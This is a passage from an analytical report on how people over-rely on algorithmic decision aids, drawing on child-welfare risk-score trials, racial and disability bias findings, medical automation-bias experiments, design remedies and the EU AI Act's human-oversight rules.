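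Group meetings may protect against deference, since a worker who wants to follow the score has to persuade colleagues. A screener in Allegheny, by contrast, decides on a recommendation alone before passing it to a supervisor. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami and her co-authors watched and interviewed the county's staff as they worked. They found that workers' reliance on the AFST depended partly on what they knew about a family beyond the model's information, how capable they believed the tool to be, and pressure from the organisation over how they used it.

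The workers also saw a mismatch between the score and their job. The AFST predicts up to two years ahead, while a screener is usually trying to judge whether a child is safe now. A screener who closes a high-scoring report may therefore accept the prediction but think the present allegation doesn't justify a visit. Counting every such decision as a rejection of the tool would exaggerate how much workers distrust it.

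*A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) also describes frustrated workers whose agencies press them to use algorithms to standardise decisions. An agency can require staff to look at a score without requiring them to agree with it, but the mandatory label comes close to requiring both.

Screeners and supervisors in Allegheny still closed about a third of the reports that carried the label, so the pressure to agree with it had limits. They would have closed far fewer if agreeing had been the only safe choice.

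### When software writes the report

Social workers also use language models to write up notes and reports. These tools produce a draft rather than a score, so a worker defers to them by signing text without correcting its mistakes. Pasting a draft straight into the case file saves a lot of typing, but the draft's wording then stays unless the worker changes it.

In September 2024 the information commissioner of Victoria, Australia, published an investigation into a child-protection worker who had used ChatGPT while preparing a report for the Children's Court. The parents faced charges over sexual offences. The father had reportedly used a doll for sexual purposes, but the report counted the doll in the parents' favour, as a sign that they were giving their child suitable toys.

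The commissioner found that the report understated the risk to the child, but the error did not change the outcome of the case. The worker had also entered sensitive personal information into ChatGPT. The commissioner ordered the department to block its child-protection staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools.

The Victorian worker had some of the advantages that helped Allegheny's screeners. The facts were in the file, and the worker was responsible for the case and knew more about it than ChatGPT did. But a mistake in a report is harder to find than a wrong score. A screener can compare a single score with their impression of the family, while the worker has to check each sentence of the report against the file, because a wrong sentence can sound as reasonable as the correct ones around it.

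One case can't show how often workers sign drafts with serious errors. Researchers could measure this by planting mistakes in drafts and counting how many social workers correct them, as they have done with doctors. The test should include omissions, because a worker reading a fluent draft may notice a false statement more easily than a missing fact.

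## Did risk scores make child-welfare decisions safer or fairer?

A risk score can change which families an agency investigates without making any child safer. The agency's own records of investigations and removals are a poor measure of safety, because the agency itself decides or recommends both. In their randomised trial of a risk score in a large Colorado county, Grimon and Mills therefore judged the tool by children's hospital visits, using statewide records.

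### Fewer hospital visits in Colorado

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Software randomly made each family's score visible to the screening team or hid it, and kept the same setting if someone reported the family again. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but did not require it. Teams recorded the score in their notes for at least 73% of the children whose scores they could see, and may sometimes have looked at it without recording it.

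Before the trial, the researchers listed six kinds of hospital visit that can be a sign of abuse or neglect. They counted visits starting 30 days after the report, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

| Hospital visits per 1,000 children | Without the score | With the score | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 543 | 474 | −13% | 0.11 |
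| Injury | 166 | 132 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | 121 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 79 | 45 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | 10 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | 10 | −16% | 0.59 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. All six measures fell, but none of the falls meets the usual standard of a p-value below 0.05 by itself. When the six are combined into one index of harm, the index falls by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than those who did not.

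Much of the benefit may have gone to a few children. About 1.5% of children without the score were among the worst-off 1% of the whole sample, compared with 0.6% of those with it, a difference of about 20 children. Grimon and Mills had not planned that test, so the result is weaker evidence.

Teams investigated about 30% of children in both groups, so the improvement did not come from investigating more families. Having the score also did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. But they seem to have chosen different families. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, and on 6% when it hadn't. Children whose reports the teams closed also had somewhat less harm afterwards if the team had seen a score.

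With the score available, teams' meeting notes were slightly more likely to mention siblings or custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior" that place the allegation in time. The fall in harm was concentrated among reports where the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear". Because the score summarised a family's past, teams may have had more attention left for what the caller had just said. Grimon and Mills can't rule out a simpler explanation, that seeing any number reminded people to think about the family's history.

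The score didn't save much time. Discussions averaged about 20 minutes and were perhaps a minute shorter with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills estimate that it saved the public $1.25 million. They assume that about 20 fewer children suffered maltreatment and that each case avoided saves $62,500 in special education, criminal justice and health care. They acknowledge that many of those children may have been victims already. Much of the savings would also go to schools, courts and hospitals rather than to the agency that pays for the tool.

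### How firm is the result?

The January 2025 version of Grimon and Mills's paper put the fall in injuries at 29%, while the February 2026 version puts it at 21%. The newer version does not appear to explain the change, but it leaves out 544 children whom an earlier draft had counted, because overflow groups had handled their reports without looking at the tool. That could have changed the estimate, but removing children whose teams never saw a score should normally make the effect look larger. The newer estimate has a 90% confidence interval from about a 2% fall to a 39% fall, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

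The random assignment also had faults. Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre, which built the tool, also ran the software that assigned families. A fault overwrote some assignments, and Grimon and Mills dropped the 238 children affected. The attempted repair then moved 80 children from the comparison group, which had no scores, to the score group. It also assigned some siblings separately and showed the team the scores if any sibling was assigned to the score group. As a result, three siblings with no mother on record had a one in eight chance of staying in the comparison group instead of one in two.

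Grimon and Mills adjusted for the number of siblings and tested how much the 80 children could affect the result. Under an extreme assumption that works against the tool, the fall in the harm index shrinks from 0.050 to 0.041 standard deviations and its p-value rises to 0.10. The result is promising, and few studies of decision aids have measured an outcome so close to what the organisation is trying to prevent. But even without that assumption, the result is only just statistically significant, so the study needs repeating.

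### People with the score against the score alone

The trial could not include a group of families for whom the score decided everything, because Colorado law requires investigations of some allegations however low the score. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened instead. They took the children whose teams had no score, ranked them by the score the tool had calculated, and supposed that an agency investigated the top 30%, the same share as the teams did. They then filled in each child's outcome:

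| Team's actual decision | Decision by score alone | Outcome assumed under the score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | What really happened |
| Close | Close | What really happened |
| Investigate | Close | What really happened, as if the visit had made no difference |
| Close | Investigate | What really happened, minus an assumed benefit from the visit |

The third row favours the score because it counts every visit the score would have skipped as useless. Nobody knows the benefit of a visit, used in the fourth row, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values. If a visit reduces harm by less than one standard deviation, teams that had the score did better than the score alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. With larger benefits, the two did about equally well, but even one standard deviation would be an enormous effect.

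In the evidence on children's health, people with the score did slightly better than people without it, but their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the score alone. Grimon and Mills's conclusion that people and the tool together outperformed either one alone is therefore too strong for this evidence. Matching the score alone still counts in favour of people using the score when the assumptions favour the score alone.

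The assumptions don't all favour the same side. If some investigations harm families, skipping those would have helped, and the calculation understates the benefit of using the score alone. But it may also overstate that benefit, because it counts every extra visit as equally useful, even though agencies had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest scores in the year before the report.

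The bigger limitation is that this score takes no account of the new allegation. An agency that relied on it alone would ignore a clear report of sexual abuse if the family had no history. It isn't surprising that people who had heard the allegation could improve on the score. A model that also used the text of the call would be harder to improve on, but the trial provides no evidence about such a model.

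Grimon and Mills also asked whether the teams should have followed the score more often. Among children who scored 20 and whose reports the teams closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team did not have the score, and only about 0.1 above when it did. A rule requiring an investigation of every child with a 20 might therefore have caught many endangered children before teams had the tool, but few afterwards. The drop has a p-value of 0.07, so it is weak evidence against a mandatory rule, and it applies only to a county where teams already use the score well.

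### More action at the top of the scale

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a second randomised trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some received a risk score alongside the usual records. The score led to more services and more foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

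| | Colorado | Northampton |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the score | Teams of about five | Supervisors |
| What they decided | Whether to investigate a new report | Which cases needed closer scrutiny |
| Response to high scores | No rise in investigations | More services and placements |
| Later reports | No significant change | Fewer |

Both trials found that a score can help, but their results differ on whether people have to act on high scores for the score to help. The stage of the decision may explain the difference. A Colorado team can investigate a family only if the new allegation meets a legal definition of abuse or neglect, however alarming the family's history is. A long-range risk score predicts something more relevant to a supervisor who is deciding how closely to watch a case. Colorado's teams also had to decide unanimously, which may have made them less likely to defer to the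 score. Both explanations are plausible but untested, because neither trial varied the stage or the size of the group. A county could test the first by randomly showing the same score at screening, during investigations, or at both.

The trials also measured success differently. A drop in later reports may mean that children are safer, but it could also result partly from the extra placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people were reporting. If the Northampton score predicts foster care, as the Colorado and Allegheny scores do, placing more high-scoring children will make the score look more accurate without showing that those placements were right. Hospital records would help settle whether the children were safer.

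A third trial, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022), doesn't settle the question. According to Grimon and Mills, it found slightly shorter discussions and some change in which families a different agency investigated, but the pandemic disrupted it and it was too small to detect effects on children. It also assigned scores to teams on particular days rather than to families. If half the meetings have a score, a family discussed three times has a one in eight chance of never being scored, so few families who come up repeatedly remain unscored for comparison.

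### Narrower racial gaps in Allegheny

About 13.5% of people in Allegheny County are Black, but around half of the reports the county receives involve a Black child. A screening tool such as the AFST can affect only how the county responds to those reports. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) tested whether the AFST widened or narrowed the gap between Black and white children in the county's responses. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were evaluating their own work, since they built the AFST, and they disclose interests in a data consultancy.

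The analysis covers 79,725 reports made between 2010 and September 2019. It excludes abuse reports, which the county must always investigate. The table shows how much more often the county investigated reports involving Black children, or removed a child within three months, and how much each gap narrowed after the county began using the tool in August 2016.

| Black–white gap, in percentage points | Before the AFST | Estimated narrowing |
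|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| Investigated, comparing reports with similar scores and allegations | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Investigated, scores of 18 to 20 only | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Removed from home | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Removed from home, using abuse reports as a comparison | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The gap narrowed mostly because the county intervened less with Black families, rather than more with white families. The unadjusted estimates imply that the share of reports investigated fell by about four percentage points for Black children and by less than one point for white children. From 2015 to 2019, the removal rate after a report fell by about 1.4 points for Black children and rose by about half a point for white children.

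This was not a randomised trial, and the estimates depend on the assumption that the gap would have stayed the same without the AFST. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no steady trend before 2016, which supports that assumption. For removals, they could also check it against abuse reports, because a score can't affect the decision to investigate those. If some other reform had made the county more even-handed, the gap should have narrowed for abuse reports too, but it barely changed. However, the estimate for removals is significant only at the 10% level, and no such check exists for investigations.

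The overall gap in investigations widened again over time, but it stayed narrower for reports with the highest scores. The software makes investigation the default for those reports, and Rittenhouse and colleagues think this default explains much of the narrowing. Their results may therefore not apply to a county that shows staff a score without setting a default.

### Did narrowing the gap leave children in danger?

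A county could make its investigations more equal by closing reports it ought to pursue. To check for this, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted the closed reports in which a child still entered foster care within six months. These fell from 15 to 12 per 1,000 reports involving white children, and from 30 to 27 per 1,000 involving Black children. Investigations that did not lead to foster care within six months also became slightly less common for both groups.

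By these figures, the county made fewer mistakes of both kinds. But the count of missed cases would also fall if caseworkers and courts became slower to remove children for unrelated reasons, and there is no comparison group because the county never closes abuse reports. Among the highest-scoring reports, investigations without a placement became more common, as expected when investigation is the default. Some of those visits may still have helped the families.

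The earlier Stanford evaluation, which the county paid for, followed the tool for only 17 months. It suggested that screening had become more accurate, particularly for white children, but it had limited power to detect changes. It also found no gain in consistency among 11 screeners, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues found a narrower kind of gain. They calculated the racial gap for each of 29 screeners and found that it varied much less between screeners after the launch.

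The two findings are compatible, because a screener can become more even-handed about race while remaining unpredictable in other ways. I would be cautious about the newer finding.

A screener needed only 20 reports in each period to qualify. With ten reports from each racial group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 points. If some screeners handled few reports before the launch and many after it, the variation would have shrunk even if no one had changed how they worked.

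### Workers who offset the score

Cheng and colleagues (2022), in a different paper from Cheng and Chouldechova's, compared the decisions of Allegheny's workers with those the AFST would have produced alone. They concluded that the workers reduced the racial disparity in the score. This is compatible with what Rittenhouse and colleagues found, because the two studies make different comparisons. People using the tool can have a smaller racial gap than people working without it, and also a smaller gap than the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical, because the AFST was not designed to work without people. That comparison is still useful to an agency deciding how much freedom to leave its staff.

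The Colorado trial had similar results. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams given the score had smaller gaps in investigations by race, ethnicity, sex and income than the score alone would have produced, although some of the estimates are imprecise. Relying on the score alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families than unaided teams did, with no sign that it would have reduced harm to those children more.

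The score also seems to have reduced a racial gap in the teams' decisions. When teams didn't see the score, their investigation rate was 43 percentage points higher for low-scoring Black children than for other low-scoring children, according to the regression table (the text of the paper gives 60). The gap almost disappeared when they saw it. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. Gaps in hospital harm also narrowed, but not significantly. Earlier versions of the paper had reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how the statistical software handled the test.

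### Does foster care measure danger?

Critics object that a model trained on past removals learns to reproduce agencies' decisions, including their prejudices. Suppose two groups of 100 children are in equal danger, but an agency removes 31 children from one group and 20 from the other. A model that can tell the groups apart, even indirectly, will rate the first group as 55% riskier.

Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study by Baron and colleagues, which found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19% of that gap, so most of it arose later, in the decisions that a foster-care score is trained to predict.

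The same problem affects some of the evidence in the tool's favour. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap in investigations between Black and white children with the same potential for maltreatment fell from roughly 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. But they measured that potential by whether a child left at home entered foster care within six months. If the county removes Black children too readily, this measure will wrongly count some of them as endangered, and part of the unfair gap will look justified.

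Hospital records are a partial check on risk scores because child-welfare workers don't write them. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found that children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment, and that this held across the main racial, sex and income groups. The score was therefore predicting more than the agency's habits. This doesn't prove that the same score means the same danger for a Black child as for a white one.

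### Poverty and disability in the data

Risk tools that draw on county databases can have more data on poor families than on rich ones, because the databases record a parent's use of a public clinic but not visits to a private therapist. The tools may also count asking for help as a warning sign. Defenders can reply that poverty does predict maltreatment, and Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent evidence that it is also one of the causes. Even so, a family that is short of money may need help with rent more than an investigation.

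The AFST also raises a legal question about disability, because the US Justice Department was concerned that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, by the human-rights data group HRDAG, describes the group's analysis of the tool for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). HRDAG found that using county mental-health services for conditions such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder could raise a family's score. Its analysts objected that such predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families and "offer no means of recourse", because a parent can't undo having used a service.

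HRDAG concluded that the AFST could be discriminating against disabled parents, but did not establish that it was. To do so, researchers would need to compare investigations of disabled and non-disabled parents whose children were in similar danger, before and after the tool was introduced. Grimon and Mills and Rittenhouse and colleagues studied race, but neither team compared families by disability. HRDAG was working for a critic of the tool, and two members of the Rittenhouse team had built it. HRDAG's article lists race among the inputs, but Rittenhouse and colleagues, who are in a position to know, write that the model does not use it. Other inputs could still act as proxies for race.

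Erin Dalton, Allegheny's director, conceded to StateScoop that the county's data contain biases, but argued that the tools help workers make "less biased decisions than gut alone". The Allegheny evidence gives her claim some support on race, but nobody in these studies collected the evidence she would need to support it on disability.

An agency could also avoid the objection by leaving out the disputed data. Colorado's model excludes disability and relies mainly on past child-welfare involvement, yet it ranked families slightly better than the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). When one child later entered foster care and another did not, Colorado's model gave the first child the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 72% for the AFST in 2019. Colorado's developers had a much larger set of past cases to learn from, so the comparison doesn't prove that disability data add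 nothing. But given this result, an agency that wants to use those data should have to show what they add.

Oregon stopped using its screening algorithm in 2022 after concerns that it would disproportionately affect Black families, and California abandoned plans for one partly for the same reason. Neither decision is evidence that the tool was biased. Both states still have to decide which families to investigate, and in Allegheny the racial gap was wider when screeners decided without a score.

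## Which designs reduce misplaced deference, and what time do they cost?

People with a tool usually beat people without one, but they often do worse than the tool alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

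The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks, with an equally accurate AI each time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
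| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as tools become more accurate than their users. They also point out that a reviewer in radiology or bail who prevents a few very serious errors may be worth having even if average accuracy doesn't improve.

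More recent evidence is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the shortfall disappears if the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found it again in newer experiments with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

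### A first judgement before the advice

If people tend to adopt the first answer they see, an organisation can hide the AI's advice until they have given their own. Psychologists call designs that make people think before they accept an answer "cognitive forcing". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several on about 200 online workers. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the AI's advice. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking.

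The evidence from doctors is less encouraging. In the experiment in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, physicians who had to commit to a diagnosis first oversaw the AI no better and took longer. *Who Does What?* cites work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse.

Users who make a judgement before seeing the advice have something to compare it with, but the comparison doesn't show which answer is right. The doctors who used the dermatology assistant CORA all answered before seeing its advice, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that it contradicted.

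### Advice first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), measured how much longer doctors take when they judge a case before seeing the AI's diagnoses. They gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group answered alone, pasted their answers into the system and then revised them. In both groups, the software could compare the doctor's reasoning with its own and point out where the two differed.

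| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own first answers | 75% | not reported separately |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and so could the 57-second difference in time. When Everett and colleagues left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the time difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. Doctors who saw the AI first did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Neither group beat the AI alone, which averaged 87%.

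This was a favourable test for showing the AI first. The AI was better than the doctors and the researchers planted no errors, so anything that drew doctors towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. The order could have a different effect with a weaker tool.

Asking the doctors first also recorded what they thought before they saw the advice. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. An organisation could count such changes in routine work by collecting first answers on even a sample of its cases.

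However, the AI's second opinion was not fully independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. It had been told to ignore the doctor's answers. A doctor could mistake this repetition of their own view for confirmation. One remedy would be to run the model on the case before giving it the doctor's answer, which would take none of the doctor's time.

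### Explanations

Explanations can increase over-reliance as well as reduce it. Software can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, and users may trust the answer because it comes with reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference on average.

A 2026 analysis found larger gains over people working alone in studies where the AI's advice came with explanations. This doesn't show that explanations reduce misplaced deference, because explanations that only made people trust the AI more would also increase the gains wherever the AI was usually right.

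Explanations may work better when people find out whether the advice was correct. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants received such feedback in only ten. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), but that estimate is based on 24 results and has an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

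A hospital can give staff feedback on their decisions more easily than a court can, because it can send biopsy results back to the radiologist who read the scan. Arranging the feedback takes staff time, even if reading it takes only a few seconds.

Another design gives only part of the explanation, so the user has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Both tasks have answers people can check by looking, which is not true of a child's risk of entering foster care.

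### Confidence signals

A tool that shows a confidence level with its advice could help users focus their checking on doubtful cases. Displaying confidence made no significant difference on average in the 2024 analysis, but a more recent trial with doctors had more promising results.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint that Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026, tested two reminders together. All 72 physicians had training in using AI. Each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The comparison group saw the recommendations without the reminders.

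The other group first saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. Each recommendation then came with a rating and a traffic light. Three language models from different companies each generated a confidence score for the recommendation, and the rating was their average. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, scores of 95%, 70% and 60% would average 75% and turn the light red.

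Doctors with the reminders scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain was about half the drop in scores that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, though the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't separate the effect on wrong advice from the effect on right advice. If the reminders changed nothing when the advice was right, they raised scores on the three flawed cases by about 15 points. If an orange or red light led doctors to reject some good advice, the reminders also did some harm, and the gain on the flawed cases must have been larger.

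This matters more in a clinic than in the trial, because a real tool should be right far more than half the time. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and the reminders add 15 points in those cases, the overall average rises by only 0.75 points. A loss of 0.8 points in the other 95% would cancel that gain.

The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers wrote mistakes into ChatGPT's recommendations, and other language models may detect those more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all three models made the same mistake, a wrong answer could get a green light. The trial also can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light.

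The reminders probably take very little of doctors' time, since a colour can be read in a second. Most of the extra time goes on checking the cases with red lights, which is where a hospital would want its doctors to spend it.

### Colleagues, planted errors and caseload limits

Evidence for the remaining designs is thin, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning and arithmetic.

A second reviewer helps most if they decide independently. If two reviewers each catch 60% of the tool's mistakes independently, together they catch 84%. If the second reviewer relaxes because a colleague has already approved the case, and catches only 20% of what remains, the pair catches 68% for twice the work of one reviewer. Group discussion takes even more staff time. The Colorado screening teams spent about 20 minutes on each report, or 100 minutes of staff time for five people. A design like the one in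 the MASAI trial takes less time because it adds the second reader only for high-risk cases.

A manager can measure over-reliance directly by planting some wrong recommendations in the queue, counting how many the staff accept, and correcting them before they affect anyone. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes such exercises. Planted errors also give staff a reason to keep checking an accurate tool, because they make errors more common. A child-welfare agency would have to use closed or fictional cases, which experienced staff might recognise.

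Drills with planted errors give only a rough measure of one worker's performance, so managers should be careful about using them to judge individuals. A worker who catches 18 of 30 planted errors has a catch rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Pooling 400 planted errors across an office would narrow the margin to about five points. The drill takes little time, but if it works, staff will check more of their real cases, which takes much longer.

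In an audit, someone decides a random sample of finished cases again without seeing the tool's answer. This usually comes too late to help the people in those cases, but it can expose a fault that affects many others. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to find such faults, because they can monitor many cases at once. Automatically comparing the inputs with the original records might have caught Allegheny's software fault long before two years had passed.

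Limiting the number of cases per reviewer can give staff enough time to check the AI's answers. If a full check takes 17 minutes, a reviewer with seven working hours can do 24 a day. A reviewer with a quota of 80 has about five minutes for each, even if the policy requires careful review. But staff with fewer cases could still glance at the AI's answer and finish early.

### Letting the model choose the cases

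All of these designs leave a person responsible for every case. In "learning to defer", a model decides some cases itself and sends the rest to a person. Developers train it to choose the option with the lower expected cost in each case:

- if the model decides: *m* × *K*
- if a person decides: *h* × *K* + *t*

To minimise the combined loss from mistakes and time spent over all cases, the model should defer to the person when the person's advantage in accuracy is worth more than their time, that is, when (*m* − *h*) × *K* > *t*. Here *m* is the chance that the model is wrong, *h* the chance that the person is wrong, *K* the loss from a mistake to everyone it affects, and *t* the value of the person's time.

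In this invented example, a mistake costs as much as 300 minutes of work, and a person takes 15 minutes per case:

| Case | Model's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Value of the person's advantage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 6% | −15 minutes | Model |
| B | 8% | 6% | 6 minutes | Model |
| C | 30% | 10% | 60 minutes | Person |
| D | 40% | 45% | −15 minutes | Model |

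This differs from sending people the cases with the lowest model confidence, as case D shows. The model's confidence is lowest on D, but a person would do even worse, so sending it to them would waste 15 minutes and make an error more likely.

| Arrangement | Expected errors in four cases | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 0.79 | 237 |
| Person decides everything | 0.67 | 261 |
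| Model defers on C only | 0.59 | 192 |

Dividing the cases between the person and the model leads to fewer errors than either would make alone and takes a quarter of the person's time. Developers can also train the model to do best on the cases that people are worst at. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wilder and others that did this with pathologists looking for breast cancer in lymph nodes.

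The method depends on knowing *m*. A model is well calibrated if it is right in about 90% of the cases where it gives 90% confidence. The errors a model makes with most confidence are the least likely to be reviewed by a person. For example, if a badly calibrated model puts its chance of error in case C at 3% instead of 30%, the case stays with the model, nobody reviews the answer, and expected errors return to 0.79.

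The person's error rate, *h*, is also hard to estimate, and it can change once the system is running. Developers estimate it from a period when reviewers saw every kind of case, but reviewers who see only hard cases may tire sooner, lose their sense of what is ordinary, or start to find problems everywhere. If their chance of error in case C rose from 10% to 28%, the total cost would be 246 minutes, more than if the model decided everything.

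An office can guard against both problems by sending reviewers a random sample of the cases that the model would have handled without them. The sample shows whether the model's confidence is justified and ensures that reviewers still see some ordinary cases, but reviewing it takes up some of the time saved.

Few researchers have tested dividing the work between people and AI. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned each of them separate parts of the task in advance, and the average gain over the better of people alone or AI alone (g = 0.22) was not significant. In the 2026 analysis, studies that divided the work had better results than those that didn't, but the two groups of studies may also have differed in other ways.

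### How much of the saving is left

The invented office with 1,000 cases needed 333 hours without its tool and 83 if staff only glanced at the answers. The table adds assumptions about how an office might use each design:

| Design | Assumption | Total hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer | People decide 25% of cases, at 20 minutes each | 83 | 250 |
| Audit | Glance at everything, decide 5% again from scratch | 100 | 233 |
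| Confidence signal | Glance at everything, fully check the 20% with a warning | 123 | 210 |
| Caseload limit | Time for a full check of everything | 283 | 50 |
| First judgement | Decide everything alone, then compare for 2 minutes | 367 | −33 |
| Second reviewer | Two full checks of everything | 567 | −233 |

The first three designs keep most of the time the tool saves because they use people's time only on selected cases. A caseload limit uses up most of that saving, and the last two designs take more time than having no tool.

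Asking people to make their own judgement before they see the AI's may add less time than this in some workplaces. It added only a minute or so per case in the trial by Everett and colleagues, probably because doctors who saw the AI first still spent more than ten minutes on each case. It adds a lot of time where the tool was saving time by letting people skip their own assessment.

The value of a confidence signal depends on how well it picks out the tool's mistakes. Suppose the office's tool makes 50 mistakes, 35 of them carry a warning, and a full check catches 80% of those. Staff then prevent 28 errors in 40 extra hours, or about 1.4 hours per error. If the warnings were no better than chance, they would cover only 10 of the mistakes, and the same 40 hours would prevent eight errors. The office can't tell how good the warnings are without auditing some of the cases that had none.

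## Do rules that require human review protect people?

Most laws on decision aids require a person to take part in the decision. Few specify how much time that person must have, and none of the main laws requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch the tool's mistakes.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, is unusual because it names automation bias. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices and tools for law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* states that the organisation using the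 system must choose overseers with competence, training and authority.

Knowing that a tool can be wrong is weak protection against its errors. Skitka's students and the doctors in Pakistan who were trained in AI had reason to know that their tools could be wrong, but wrong advice still made them do worse. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between suppliers and users. This matters because a hospital, not its software supplier, decides how many scans a radiologist reads in a day.

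The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border agencies can be exempt where the law treats the requirement as disproportionate. Article 14 has no similar rule for medical diagnoses.

None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

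### When a score counts as the decision

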